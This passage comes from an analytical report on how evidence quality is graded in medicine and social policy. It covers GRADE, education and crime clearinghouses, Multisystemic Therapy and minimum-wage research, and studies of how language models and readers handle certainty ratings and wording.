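Researchers have also tried to predict GRADE ratings directly. Mayo Clinic Platform describes EvidenceGRADEr, a neural network (unrelated to OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade) that was about 70 percent accurate on risk of bias and imprecision but did poorly on inconsistency and publication bias. This makes sense because a paper may describe its own methods and sample size, but detecting inconsistency requires comparing studies, and publication bias concerns unpublished ones.

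Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-5 on questions from about 8,500 Cochrane reviews, without giving it the reviews or their studies. It answered 67.8 percent of the questions correctly, but correctly rated the overall quality of the evidence for only 38.8 percent. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 60.3 and 32.1 percent, respectively. The correct answer was "yes" for 61 percent of the questions, so always answering "yes" would have done about as well as GPT-4o-mini on them.

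Like Tayebi Arasteh's study of clinical claims, this mostly tests what models remember. GPT-5's answers were correct 79 percent of the time for the most cited reviews and 59 percent for the least cited. The labels are also rough, because GPT-4o produced them from the reviews' abstracts and gave each review a single quality level, while Cochrane reviewers rate each outcome separately.

GPT-5 was especially poor at identifying reviews in which randomised trials and observational studies disagreed, with an F1 score of 0.13. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini scored the evidence behind the American Heart Association's recommendations from 1 to 5. Its average score was just over 4 for recommendations with the best evidence and 3.6 to 3.8 for those based on limited data or expert opinion. The scores were in the right order, but a reader who saw 3.7 out of 5 would not guess that a recommendation might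 be based only on expert opinion.

### What people would have to decide

Wu and colleagues accept AI-assisted ratings on the condition that speed does not come at the expense of trustworthiness, and want Core GRADE's principles to guide them. Guyatt, whose group is building a tool for such ratings, has since listed decisions that a reviewer must make or check. Several of them would change the cholera rating:

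- **The threshold.** If it is the smallest effect that patients would care about, reviewers have to set it for every outcome.
- **The risk without treatment.** If 10 in 1,000 unvaccinated people would get cholera, a risk ratio of 0.36 means 6.4 fewer cases per 1,000. If 1 in 1,000 would, it means 0.64 fewer, which may not justify a vaccination campaign.
- **The statistical model.** The random-effects interval includes effects smaller than half, and the fixed-effect interval does not.
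- **The cut-off for risk of bias.** Suppose the Bhattacharya trial were at high risk of bias, and reviewers lowered the grade whenever such trials supplied more than 60 percent of the weight. They would lower it under the fixed-effect model, where that trial has 65 percent of the weight, but not under the random-effects model, where it has 51 percent.
- **Subgroups.** Reviewers should name possible explanations for disagreement, and say which group they expect to benefit more. With only two trials, almost any difference between them could explain the gap.

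When an estimate is close to no effect, reviewers also have to decide whether to rate the claim that the treatment makes little or no difference instead. Guyatt wants the AI to justify all its key decisions so that somebody with a deep understanding of GRADE can check them. This is a demanding condition for a chatbot because most of its users lack that understanding. A developer could have experts settle the general choices in advance, such as the cut-off for risk of bias, and publish them. But the threshold depends on what the user wants to know, so the system would have to ask the user or show the grade for more than one threshold.

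Checking every judgment would use up much of the time that AI saves. In *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (2024), Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues tested a way to check fewer judgments, though not with GRADE. One person and one model rated each item separately, and a second person looked only at the items on which they disagreed. On AMSTAR, a checklist for the quality of systematic reviews, the best model alone was right 74 percent of the time and a single person 89 percent. When the person and a model agreed, they were right 91 to 95 percent of the time, and only 27 to 30 percent of the items needed a second person. These figures are somewhat too favorable, because the person in each pair had also helped to set the correct answers.

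The arrangement saved much less work on PRECIS-2, a tool for judging how closely a trial resembles ordinary medical practice, because 71 to 76 percent of the items went to a second person. With AMSTAR, raters mostly check whether reviewers took a particular step, while with PRECIS-2 they choose a position on a five-point scale. Deciding whether two cholera trials disagree enough to lower a grade is probably more like rating with PRECIS-2.

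## Grading evidence on social policy

Unlike the two cholera trials, which tested the same vaccine, two trials of a school tutoring programme may have little in common beyond the name, because the tutors, the pupils and the lessons it replaces all differ. Trials of a curriculum also can't use a placebo, because teachers know which curriculum they are teaching. Governments seldom assign a new benefit by lottery, so most evidence on such policies starts at low under GRADE. If nearly all the evidence is rated low, the grade can't help a school choose between two reading programmes.

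Organisations that rate evidence on schools, crime and welfare have therefore written their own rules. Many are clearinghouses, which rate social programmes by the evidence that they work. Buckley, Fishbein and Wollman (2025), in *AI-Augmented Clearinghouse to Facilitate Evidence-Based Decision-Making and Social Spending*, report up to 24 clearinghouses in the United States and Europe.

### What each scheme rates

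| Scheme | What it rates | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| What Works Clearinghouse (US schools) | A study and, separately, a programme's results | For a study, sound methods, whatever it found |
| Evidence tiers in US education law | A programme or practice | For the top three tiers, one suitable study that found a benefit |
| Education Endowment Foundation padlocks (English schools) | The pooled result for a teaching approach and, separately, a single trial | No pass mark: zero to five padlocks |
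| Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (crime) | A study's design | Level 3 of 5 |
| EMMIE (UK policing) | What systematic reviews report on five topics | No pass mark |
| Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development (US) | A named programme | One good randomised trial, or two good studies of another kind, with a benefit |
| Campbell reviews (social policy worldwide) | A pooled result | No pass mark |

The What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) belongs to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. Its reviewers rate a study as "meets standards without reservations" if, for example, it is a randomised trial that lost few participants. A trial with many dropouts, or a comparison of groups that weren't randomly assigned, can meet the standards "with reservations" if the groups were similar at the start. Such a study fails if the groups initially differed by more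 than 0.25 standard deviations. If they differed by between 0.05 and 0.25, the researchers must have adjusted their results for the difference.

REL Midwest's *Aligning Evidence-based Clearinghouses with the ESSA Tiers of Evidence* (2018) notes that these ratings depend on the strength of a study's methods. A trial that found no benefit can therefore still get the top rating, and readers can easily mistake that rating for a verdict on the programme. Even CEBC's *Guide to Comparing Clearinghouses for Evidence-Based Programs* (2026), which a Californian child-welfare clearinghouse wrote in 2018 to clear up such confusion, lists "meets evidence standards" among programme ratings. A chatbot could easily make the same mistake and report that a failed programme "meets federal standards".

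The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, a US education law, rates the evidence for programmes in four tiers. A programme has "strong" evidence if at least one well-designed experiment found a statistically significant benefit. "Moderate" evidence requires such a finding from a quasi-experiment, which compares groups that researchers did not form at random, and "promising" evidence requires one from a correlational study with statistical controls. For the fourth tier, a school needs only a research-based reason to expect a benefit and a plan to study the effects.

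Federal guidance adds that the study behind a "strong" or "moderate" rating should be large and cover more than one site. Significant harm in another sound study can override the rating, but trials that found no significant effect do not. If ten teams each test a useless programme, and each has a 2.5 percent chance of finding a significant benefit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22 percent. The programme could then qualify as having strong evidence even if the other nine trials found no significant benefit.

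The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, pools studies of a general approach such as one-to-one tuition and rates the strength of the evidence in padlocks. The rating depends first on the number of studies. An approach loses padlocks if too few of the studies were randomised, if too few had independent evaluators, or if their results vary for unexplained reasons. The foundation also awards padlocks to the individual trials it funds, based on their design, size and dropout rate. An AI answer that reports "four padlocks" should therefore specify whether the rating is for one trial or for all the pooled studies of an approach.

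Lawrence Sherman and colleagues at the University of Maryland devised the Maryland scale for a 1997 report to the US Congress on crime prevention. At level 1, a study shows only a correlation between a programme and lower crime. Level 2 typically compares crime before and after the programme, and level 3 adds a comparison area. Level 4 compares many places while controlling for other differences, and level 5 is a randomised trial. Sherman's team concluded that a programme "works" if at least two studies at level 3 or above found a benefit and most of the other evidence agreed.

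EMMIE stands for effect, mechanism, moderators, implementation and economic cost. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, uses it in its online toolkit to rate how well systematic reviews cover each of these. A review of street lighting, for example, might have good evidence that crime falls (effect) but little on why it falls (mechanism) or where (moderators). Separate ratings suit social policy because a police chief in Cardiff needs to know whether a result from Chicago will hold there. An AI answer that reported only the effect would omit this information.

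Blueprints rates a programme "Promising" if it meets four criteria, which Buckley and colleagues list: a clear theory and target group, sound evaluations, consistent and statistically significant benefits, and materials that let others deliver it. "Model" programmes also need a second good study and an effect that lasts at least a year after the programme ends. "Model Plus" programmes must meet all these requirements and have a successful trial by an independent team.

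The Campbell Collaboration reviews evidence on social policy, as Cochrane does for medicine. Its reviewers pool every eligible study, including those that found no effect, and some reviewers rate the result with GRADE.

Public agencies often reduce these ratings to a yes or no. *Clearinghouses and Ratings*, from the Maryland Governor's Office for Children, accepts every programme that Blueprints lists, and accepts WWC ratings of "strong", "moderate" and "promising" alike.

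### How often clearinghouses agree

*How Consistent Are Meanings of “Evidence-Based”?* (Wadhwa, Zheng and Cook, 2024) examined the rules of 12 education clearinghouses and compared the ratings they gave the same programmes. *What Does ‘Evidence-Based’ Mean?* (Sparks, 2024) reports the results for nearly 1,360 programmes and 10 clearinghouses. Eighty-three percent of the programmes had a rating from only one clearinghouse. Fewer than a third of the roughly 230 programmes with more than one rating had consistent ratings.

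When clearinghouses agreed about a programme, they mostly agreed that it didn't work. At most about 40 of the 1,360 programmes had "effective" ratings from two clearinghouses.

Some mismatches between ratings are milder than they sound. Five clearinghouses rated Peer-Assisted Learning Strategies, in which pupils tutor one another in maths and reading. One recommended it and another called it promising, so those two may nearly agree. A third recommended only the maths version, which contradicts a fourth that found neither version promising. The fifth recommended it for some outcomes but not others.

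Wadhwa and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the clearinghouses' rules, which differ on which outcomes count, how large and long a study must be, and whether it must be randomised. Similarly, Fagan and Buchanan (2016), in *What works in crime prevention?*, compared three registries of crime prevention programmes and showed that the rigour of a registry's methods affects how many programmes it calls evidence-based.

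Lee-Easton and Magura (2023), in *Discrepancies in Ratings of Behavioral Healthcare Interventions Among Evidence-Based Program Resources Websites*, tested this explanation on 15 websites and also concluded that differing criteria were the main cause. Their figures don't support that conclusion well. Pairs of websites that shared more risk-of-bias criteria were less likely to agree, the opposite of what the explanation implies, and the correlation was tiny (−0.12, or about 1 percent of the variation). They also found no link between agreement and the studies that the two websites used, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

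Critics of the WWC disagree about whether it is too strict or too lenient. A critique on Social Science Space argues that it discards too much evidence, because it applies a threshold to each study instead of weighing all the studies together. The critique's example is Reading Mastery, a curriculum with 131 studies. Straight Talk on Evidence argues that the WWC gives some ineffective programmes favourable ratings because it credits effects on outcomes that are preliminary or don't matter much. Both criticisms could be right, because the WWC could exclude too many studies and still give too much credit to minor outcomes in the studies it accepts.

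Many ratings also rest on very little research. *Program Ratings*, from the US Department of Justice's clearinghouse CrimeSolutions, shows that 595 of the 703 programmes rated by September 2023 were rated on the basis of a single study. These include 62 of the 93 programmes in the top category, "Effective". An AI system that reports such a rating should also give the number of studies behind it.

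### Multisystemic Therapy

Multisystemic Therapy (MST) is a treatment for young people with serious behaviour problems, many of them offenders. A therapist works with the whole family for three to five months, and with the young person's school and friends, and is available day and night. Blueprints gives MST its highest rating, Model Plus. According to Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development's *Multisystemic Therapy® (MST®)*, 5 of the 23 studies it reviewed meet its standards:

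| Trial | Young people | Benefits that Blueprints credits |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1995, by MST's developers | 176 | Fewer re-arrested over four years, better family relations |
| Norway, 2004 | 100 | Fewer placements away from home, better social skills |
| United States, 2013 | 164 | Fewer behaviour problems, less absence from school |
| Netherlands, 2013 | 256 | Fewer property offences and conduct problems |
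| London, 2011 | 108 | Fewer offences after 18 months, less aggression |

The Campbell review, by Julia Littell and colleagues, pooled 23 randomised trials from a search up to March 2020. Its summary, Campbell Collaboration's *Multisystemic Therapy® for social, emotional, and behavioural problems in youth*, reports that MST reduces arrests, convictions and placements away from home in the United States but not in other countries. The reviewers found no overall effect on drug use, school outcomes or relations with peers. Ninety-six percent of the trials had a high risk of bias on at least one indicator, and GRADE ratings for the main outcomes were mostly low to moderate. The only high rating was for the evidence on placements outside the United States, where the reviewers found no reduction, although Blueprints credits MST with reducing placements in Norway.

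The two bodies used different rules for counting trials. Blueprints requires a benefit as well as sound methods, so a well-run trial that found nothing can't be one of the five. Readers who see "5 of 23" can't tell how many of the other 18 were badly run and how many found no effect. A third rating, Social Programs That Work's *Multisystemic Therapy*, counts well-conducted trials whatever their result. Of the seven it counts, three found large reductions in crime and four found no significant effect. It rates MST "Suggestive", the lowest of its three tiers.

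The alternative to MST also varies by country. Young people in US control groups usually got little help, while those elsewhere had stronger public services. MST may therefore help about equally everywhere but outperform only the weaker US alternative. The Campbell reviewers think country explains the varying results better than the developers' involvement or the risk of bias, but the three overlap too much to separate with confidence.

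A large British trial, START, found no benefit. It randomised 684 families, more than six times as many as the London trial that Blueprints credits. After five years, 55 percent of the MST group had a conviction, compared with 53 percent of the group that got usual services. The conviction figures come from *Multi-Systemic Therapy* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2022), a report for the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity that rates ways of preventing youth violence.

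Gaffney and colleagues turned effect sizes from the Campbell review into percentages, which are easier to read but depend on assumptions. After one year, the effect on the number of arrests or convictions was d = 0.19, where d measures the gap between groups in standard deviations. They converted this to an odds ratio:

ln(OR) = d / 0.5513 = 0.345, so OR = 1.41

If 50 of every 100 young people in the control group reoffend, their odds of reoffending are 1 to 1. Dividing by the odds ratio of 1.41 gives odds of 0.71 for the MST group, or 41.5 in 100, which is 17 percent fewer. If only 20 in 100 would reoffend, the same odds ratio gives 15 in 100, or 25 percent fewer. A chatbot that quoted "17 percent" to a town with less reoffending would therefore noticeably understate the relative reduction, although Gaffney and colleagues say that the assumed reoffending rate makes little difference.

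Their headline figure, a 16 percent reduction in violent offending, comes from a different review. They prefer it because it measures violence directly, although it isn't statistically significant and they judged that review's methods weaker than the Campbell review's. They give it an evidence rating of 2 and call MST's overall effect on crime and violence unclear.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Does Multisystemic Therapy stop young offenders from reoffending?" If it deferred to Blueprints, it would say something like this:

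> Yes. MST has the highest Blueprints rating, Model Plus. Five trials meet the Blueprints standards, four of them by independent researchers. In one, fewer young offenders were re-arrested over four years.

If it deferred to the Campbell review, it would say:

> MST reduces arrests and convictions in the United States, but trials in other high-income countries have not shown this. Most of the evidence is of low to moderate certainty, and a new trial could find either a benefit or a harm.

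Both answers report their source accurately. The first supports the claim that MST has reduced offending in some good trials, and the second rates the claim that it does so on average. A council in Leeds deciding whether to pay for MST needs to know whether it reduces offending on average in countries like its own. The Blueprints page also gives a net benefit of $19,768 per person, but that estimate is for Washington State, and Blueprints warns against applying it elsewhere.

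A system could also go wrong by counting endorsements. The Blueprints page lists "Effective" ratings from CrimeSolutions and from the Model Programs Guide, a federal site on youth crime. Elliott (2020) names these two and Blueprints as the three regularly maintained online registries for young offenders, so a chatbot might report that all three endorse MST. But CEBC's guide explains that the Model Programs Guide uses the same reviews and ratings as CrimeSolutions, so the two "Effective" ratings are a single judgment. The page's fourth endorsement is a score from a registry that SAMHSA, the federal mental health agency, suspended in 2018.

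### Which US ratings are still maintained

Ratings usually stay online after a clearinghouse stops updating them. *Clearinghouse Standards of Evidence on the Transparency, Openness, and Reproducibility* counted ten federal clearinghouses as of October 2020, three of which had stopped doing new reviews. A looser collection of resources replaced the suspended SAMHSA registry. By April 2018, nearly half of the new site's 138 entries were expert consensus or guidelines, according to *Suspension of the National Registry of Evidence-Based Programs and Practices*.

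The WWC has survived, but with far fewer resources. In February 2025, the government cancelled many contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences, including *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)*, a $23.3 million contract that had run for less than a month. The institute's staff fell from 191 to 30, Pyati reports for the Association of American Universities.

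Congress still gave the institute about $790 million for fiscal 2026, according to IHEP's *Lawmakers maintain support for Institute of Education Sciences* (2026), but appropriated money can go unspent. In April 2026, Knowledge Alliance (2026) warned that nearly 36 percent of the previous year's funding, or $289 million, could lapse at the end of September.

The WWC nevertheless completed 271 study reviews between October 2025 and early February 2026, according to Education Research Report's *What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews* (2026). That work may not continue, because a February strategy report from the Institute of Education Sciences (2026) recommends that the WWC stop reviewing individual studies and programmes as they come up and concentrate on practice guides for teachers. The institute also plans to change how it awards its two main research grants, in ways that seem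 partly to follow the report, according to Education Week (2026).

For other schemes, the date on the entry matters more than whether the scheme still has funding. Social Programs That Work last updated its MST page in July 2020, and the federal Prevention Services Clearinghouse's *Multisystemic Therapy* (2020) lists February 2020 as its last review date. Both predate the 2021 Campbell review. Blueprints is privately funded, which protects it from federal budget cuts but not from a donor withdrawing support.

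The strategy report proposes that AI take over part of the WWC's work, since comprehensive reviews can take up to three years and many people now use AI to look for evidence. AI would first synthesise the findings on a topic, and the institute would then decide how many studies merit a full review. The synthesis would therefore include studies that nobody had yet checked for flaws.

The report also suggests opening the WWC's data to other software, which would let a chatbot look up ratings directly. Its example of a useful request is "Summarize all literacy interventions for grades 3-5 with positive effects." A chatbot that followed this literally would leave out every programme that had failed, along with any failed trials of the successful ones. It would be better to request all the programmes the WWC has reviewed, with their results.

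Buckley and colleagues, one of whom works for Blueprints, propose but have not tested a chatbot that would explain how Blueprints' ratings compare with those of other clearinghouses. It would often have little evidence on whether a programme suits a particular place. Of 292 effective prevention programmes in an earlier synthesis they cite, only 28 percent had been tested for differences in effect by economic disadvantage, and almost none for differences between rural and urban areas.

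Few researchers have tested whether language models can rate evidence on social policy. The World Bank tested whether ImpactAI could find trials of development programmes, but not whether it could rate them. Researchers could hide CrimeSolutions' ratings of 703 programmes, as Lacombe and colleagues did with the IPCC's labels, and ask a model to rate the programmes from the underlying studies. They would first have to decide what counts as a correct rating, because Blueprints and the Campbell review disagree about MST.

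### Minimum wages and employment

None of these schemes works well for judging whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. A minimum wage has no training manual or licensed provider, so it could not meet Blueprints' fourth criterion. Under GRADE, the evidence on it would start with a rating of low.

The Maryland scale can rate the studies of New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase, but it doesn't help to choose between them. The state raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase, and reported in 1994 that New Jersey had not lost jobs as a result. In 2000, David Neumark and William Wascher used payroll records from fast-food restaurants in the same states and found that New Jersey had lost jobs because of the increase.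 Both studies compare two areas before and after a change, so both are at level 3.

Economists mostly disagree about what would have happened without the increase, which these levels don't measure. One side prefers to compare neighbouring areas because their economies are alike. The other side objects that this discards useful data and that neighbours may not be the best match. A reviewer can't judge this from the type of study and needs to know the labour market.

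Summaries of the research can also sound more opposed than they are. Neumark and Peter Shirley reported in 2022 that about 79 percent of the US studies they collected had found a negative effect on jobs. This is vote counting, which shows the usual direction of the results but not their size. Arindrajit Dube and Ben Zipperer measured size in 2024, using the own-wage elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in a group's employment / percentage change in its average wage

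The median across 72 studies was −0.13, which means that if a higher minimum wage raised a group's average wage by 10 percent, employment in the group would fall by 1.3 percent. The group's total pay would still rise by 8.6 percent (1.10 × 0.987 = 1.086), although the people who lost their jobs would be worse off. Most studies can therefore find job losses even though the typical loss is small compared with the gain in pay.

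A median is not a grade either, because it weights weak and strong studies equally and doesn't correct for publication bias. It is also a poor guide to the effects of an increase larger than any in the data. In 2019, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a federal minimum wage of $15 by 2025 would eliminate 1.3 million jobs, with a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between about zero and 3.7 million. An answer can report a forecast like this as long as it includes the wage, the year and the range.

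EMMIE is a useful checklist for the rest of the answer, even though the College of Policing designed it for evidence on crime. The mechanism matters because an employer with few local competitors may be paying workers less than they are worth to it, and can then raise pay without cutting jobs. The main moderator is how high the new minimum is compared with typical local wages, since a $15 minimum raises pay for a far larger share of workers in rural Mississippi than in Seattle.

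If someone asked whether their state should expect job losses from a moderate increase, a system could answer like this:

> Some jobs would probably be lost if the minimum wage rose, but most US studies suggest the losses would be small compared with the increase in low-paid workers' wages. Economists disagree about which places make a fair comparison, and the choice affects the result. The risk is greater if the new minimum is high compared with wages in your area. This is a summary of published research, not an expert panel's grade.

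## Wording the conclusion and showing the grade

A model might write that a moderate increase in the minimum wage would "probably" eliminate some jobs. In everyday English, "probably" means more likely than not, but under GRADE's rules it means that reviewers rated the evidence as moderate certainty. No panel has given the evidence on minimum wages that rating. A system that grades evidence therefore has to control how it uses words like "probably" as well as its labels.

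### From a grade to a sentence

Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, give standard wordings for each combination of certainty and size of effect. Review authors take the certainty rating, decide how large the effect is, and choose from the matching sentences. For a drug that might prevent migraine attacks, the options include these:

| Certainty | Large effect | Small but important effect | Little or no effect |
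|---|---|---|---|
| High | The drug results in a large reduction in attacks | The drug reduces attacks slightly | The drug results in little to no difference in attacks |
| Moderate | The drug probably results in a large reduction | The drug probably reduces attacks slightly | The drug probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | The drug may result in a large reduction | The drug may reduce attacks slightly | The drug may result in little to no difference |
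| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

Authors may also write "likely" instead of "probably". An AI system should avoid "likely", because on the IPCC's scale it means a probability of at least 66 percent, and moderate certainty has no number attached. A reader who saw both uses in one answer could not tell them apart.

The wording for the size of an effect depends on the best estimate, not the confidence interval, because the certainty rating already accounts for the interval. Suppose the best estimate is that a treatment raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, and patients would notice a change of 1 point. If the certainty is low, the standard wording is that the treatment "may increase quality of life". If the best estimate were 0.3 points, the wording would be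 "may have little to no effect". Many people would write "no effect" in the first example because the interval includes zero, and language models made the same mistake in the MedEvidence tests. A system that based its wording on the estimate and a threshold would avoid it.

Authors also have to judge an effect's size in absolute terms, because the same relative reduction can prevent few cases or many, as with the cholera vaccine. Santesso and colleagues expect that most people would call 3 fewer hip fractures per 1,000 a small effect, and that many would call 32 fewer per 1,000 a moderate to large effect.

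When certainty is very low, writers can leave out the direction of the effect or include it, as in "The drug may reduce attacks, but the evidence is very uncertain." Including the direction suits ratings that border on low. For the herbal extract, with its single trial of 30 people, a chatbot should leave the direction out, because someone skimming the answer might stop reading at "may reduce attacks".

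Santesso and colleagues tested draft wordings in workshops and in a survey of 110 people, 72 percent of whom specialised in the methods of reviews or guidelines. The respondents had few objections to "probably" for moderate certainty but more to the wordings for low certainty. Some complained that "may" could equally mean "may not", and 57 percent found "suggests" unacceptable. The team had planned to revise any wording that more than 40 percent rejected, but it kept "suggests" as an option. The survey measured whether specialists liked the wordings, not whether patients understand them.

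The sentence also needs a reason for the grade. The reporting rules in *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* require reviewers to give the certainty for each important outcome, explain why they lowered it, and repeat it wherever they report the result. An answer that shows the grade only in a pop-up window would not meet these rules.

### How readers take the words

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, tested understanding directly, in one randomised trial in the United States and another in Norway. Adults who didn't wear glasses read a summary of a real study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19 infection. Some summaries described the uncertainty in GRADE's language, some in plain language, and some not at all. The researchers then asked how sure the readers were about the benefit and compared their answers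 with what the evidence supported:

| Wording | Correct, United States | Correct, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit statement of uncertainty | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE language | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Holst and colleagues' conclusion that plain language helps and GRADE language does not is a little too strong. Each percentage comes from fewer than 100 people, and in the United States the two wordings were only 4 points apart. On another question, whether enough is known to be sure, plain language roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 2.05, 1.17 to 3.57). The odds ratio for GRADE language was 1.34 (0.79 to 2.28), a range that includes both no effect and a doubling of the odds. So GRADE's wording might help less than plain language, or about as much.

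More troubling, few readers understood any version. Even with plain language, most of the Americans got the question about benefit wrong. The American analysis also excluded about a quarter of the people randomised, for reasons such as finishing in under three minutes or failing an attention check. People who skim a chatbot's answer on a phone would probably do worse.

Giving readers the margin of error helped them answer a separate question about how precise the result was. Between 21 and 36 percent of readers who saw it answered correctly, compared with 0 to 4 percent of those who didn't see it.

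A label can also change what people believe about the treatment. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed 2,140 Americans an infographic about eye protection and COVID-19. People who learned that the evidence was of low quality trusted it less than people who saw no label, and thought eye protection was less effective. Both differences were small (0.25 and 0.19 standard deviations). Readers seem to assume that unlabelled evidence is better than low quality, so leaving the label out can also influence what they believe.

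Readers can reasonably think a treatment less effective after seeing "low quality", since someone who already doubted that glasses stop a virus has reason to keep doubting it. But a participant in *Co-design workshops to develop evidence synthesis summary formats*, a study with people who develop clinical guidelines, warned that some readers can misread "very low certainty" as meaning that a treatment doesn't work.

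Readers tend to interpret the IPCC's probability terms as closer to the middle of the scale than intended. According to Fordham University, when people in an international study read that heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent, most took this to mean a probability of around 70 percent, but the IPCC means at least 90 percent. Printing the number beside the word doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Publishing the definitions separately helps much less. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites an experiment in which giving people the IPCC's conversion table only slightly improved their readings.

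Medical terms have the same problem. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* combined results from many studies and found that, on average, people took "rare" to mean 10 percent. On European medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people.

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that words such as "unlikely" may lead people to doubt the evidence and the agreement among scientists. A reader who learns that a sudden collapse of an ice sheet is "unlikely" might conclude that scientists know little about it, even if they have good evidence that the probability is low. The wording "a probability of 0 to 33 percent, with high confidence" is more awkward but harder to misread.

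### When a summary claims more than the study

Standard wordings only help if the rest of the answer stays within the evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three ways in which a summary could broaden a finding:

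- It drops the quantities or the particular group, as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such sentences generics.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that a result in one sample becomes a standing fact.
- It turns a finding into advice.

In one case, a trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were already taking other drugs. Llama 3.3 70B left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

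The researchers also varied the prompt. One version just asked for a summary, and another told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. On 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 already contained a broad conclusion, several models gave these results:

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple prompt | With the accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
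| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Most models did worse when told to be accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction backfired, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does. A simpler explanation is that "inaccuracies" is too vague, since a broad conclusion isn't obviously inaccurate. Belem and colleagues got better results by telling models specifically to keep the original certainty. The two experiments used different models and measures, but a developer would do well to name the specific fault to avoid. Setting the temperature (the randomness of a model's word choices) to zero also cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent.

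People did better than the models on full articles. The researchers compared summaries by three models with summaries medical experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, and the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of including a broad conclusion. Those experts write for other doctors, so the gap might be smaller compared with summaries by press officers or journalists.

The measure is stricter than it looks. In the detailed counts for the four older models, under every prompt, the number of summaries counted as overgeneralised equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present. Some of those changes are mild, such as "was frequent" becoming "is common". GRADE's own sentences are also in the present tense, so "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" would count as a generalisation, although it is the approved wording for high certainty. But GRADE's raters have looked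 at all the studies and asked whether they apply to the people in question, while a model summarising one trial has done neither. A sensible rule for a graded answer is to describe single studies in the past tense and use the present only for a graded body of evidence.

The finding that newer models generalised more also has limits. It held for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3, but not clearly for ChatGPT-4.5 or Claude. The researchers ran their last tests in March 2025.

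Even an approved sentence can reach further than its author meant. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate 18 research findings, including one about statins. Laypeople judged the generic versions more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still. The obvious remedy is to name the population in the sentence. For the cholera vaccine, a graded answer might read:

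> In places where cholera is common, two doses of this vaccine probably reduce cases over two years. If 10 in every 1,000 unvaccinated people would catch cholera, about 6 fewer would catch it with the vaccine (2 to 8 fewer). Cochrane's reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate, which means the true effect is probably close to this figure but could be quite different. The trials took place in India and Bangladesh.

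A model that can read only the abstract may lack the information to write such an answer. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study tested one model on a small set of journals. Still, many research tools have only the abstracts of paywalled papers.

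### EvidenceGrade

OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade on 10 July 2026, for a product that more than 690,000 US physicians use. Fierce Healthcare reports how it works, from an interview with the company's founder, Daniel Nadler. The system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores every paper it has retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance, using a model that the company trained to weigh study design, consistency, precision and how directly the evidence applies. The result is a letter:

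| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best designs achievable for the question: randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-run prospective cohorts or registries, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limits, such as modest samples, stand-in outcomes, or observational evidence about a treatment |
| C | Narrative reviews or expert opinion, or better designs with several serious limits |
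| D | Case reports, laboratory or animal studies, or reasoning from how the body works |
| U | The system could not assign a grade |

OpenEvidence (2026) describes this as a new method that builds on GRADE. The letters don't match GRADE's four levels, but they look similar enough that a doctor could easily treat A as "high" and D as "very low".

One reason is the phrase "best achievable". Nobody will randomise pregnant women to years of a painkiller to see what happens to their children, so the best evidence on that question will come from cohorts. Such evidence starts at low under GRADE, but well-run cohorts can earn an A under EvidenceGrade's definitions. From that A, a doctor would learn that researchers have done about as well as they can, but not how close the answer is to the truth, which is what she needs to know when a patient asks.

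Guidelines cause a similar mismatch. GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. Panels sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence, for example when a treatment is cheap and the disease is deadly. If a guideline with a strong recommendation can count towards an A, the letter may partly reflect the panel's judgment about costs and values.

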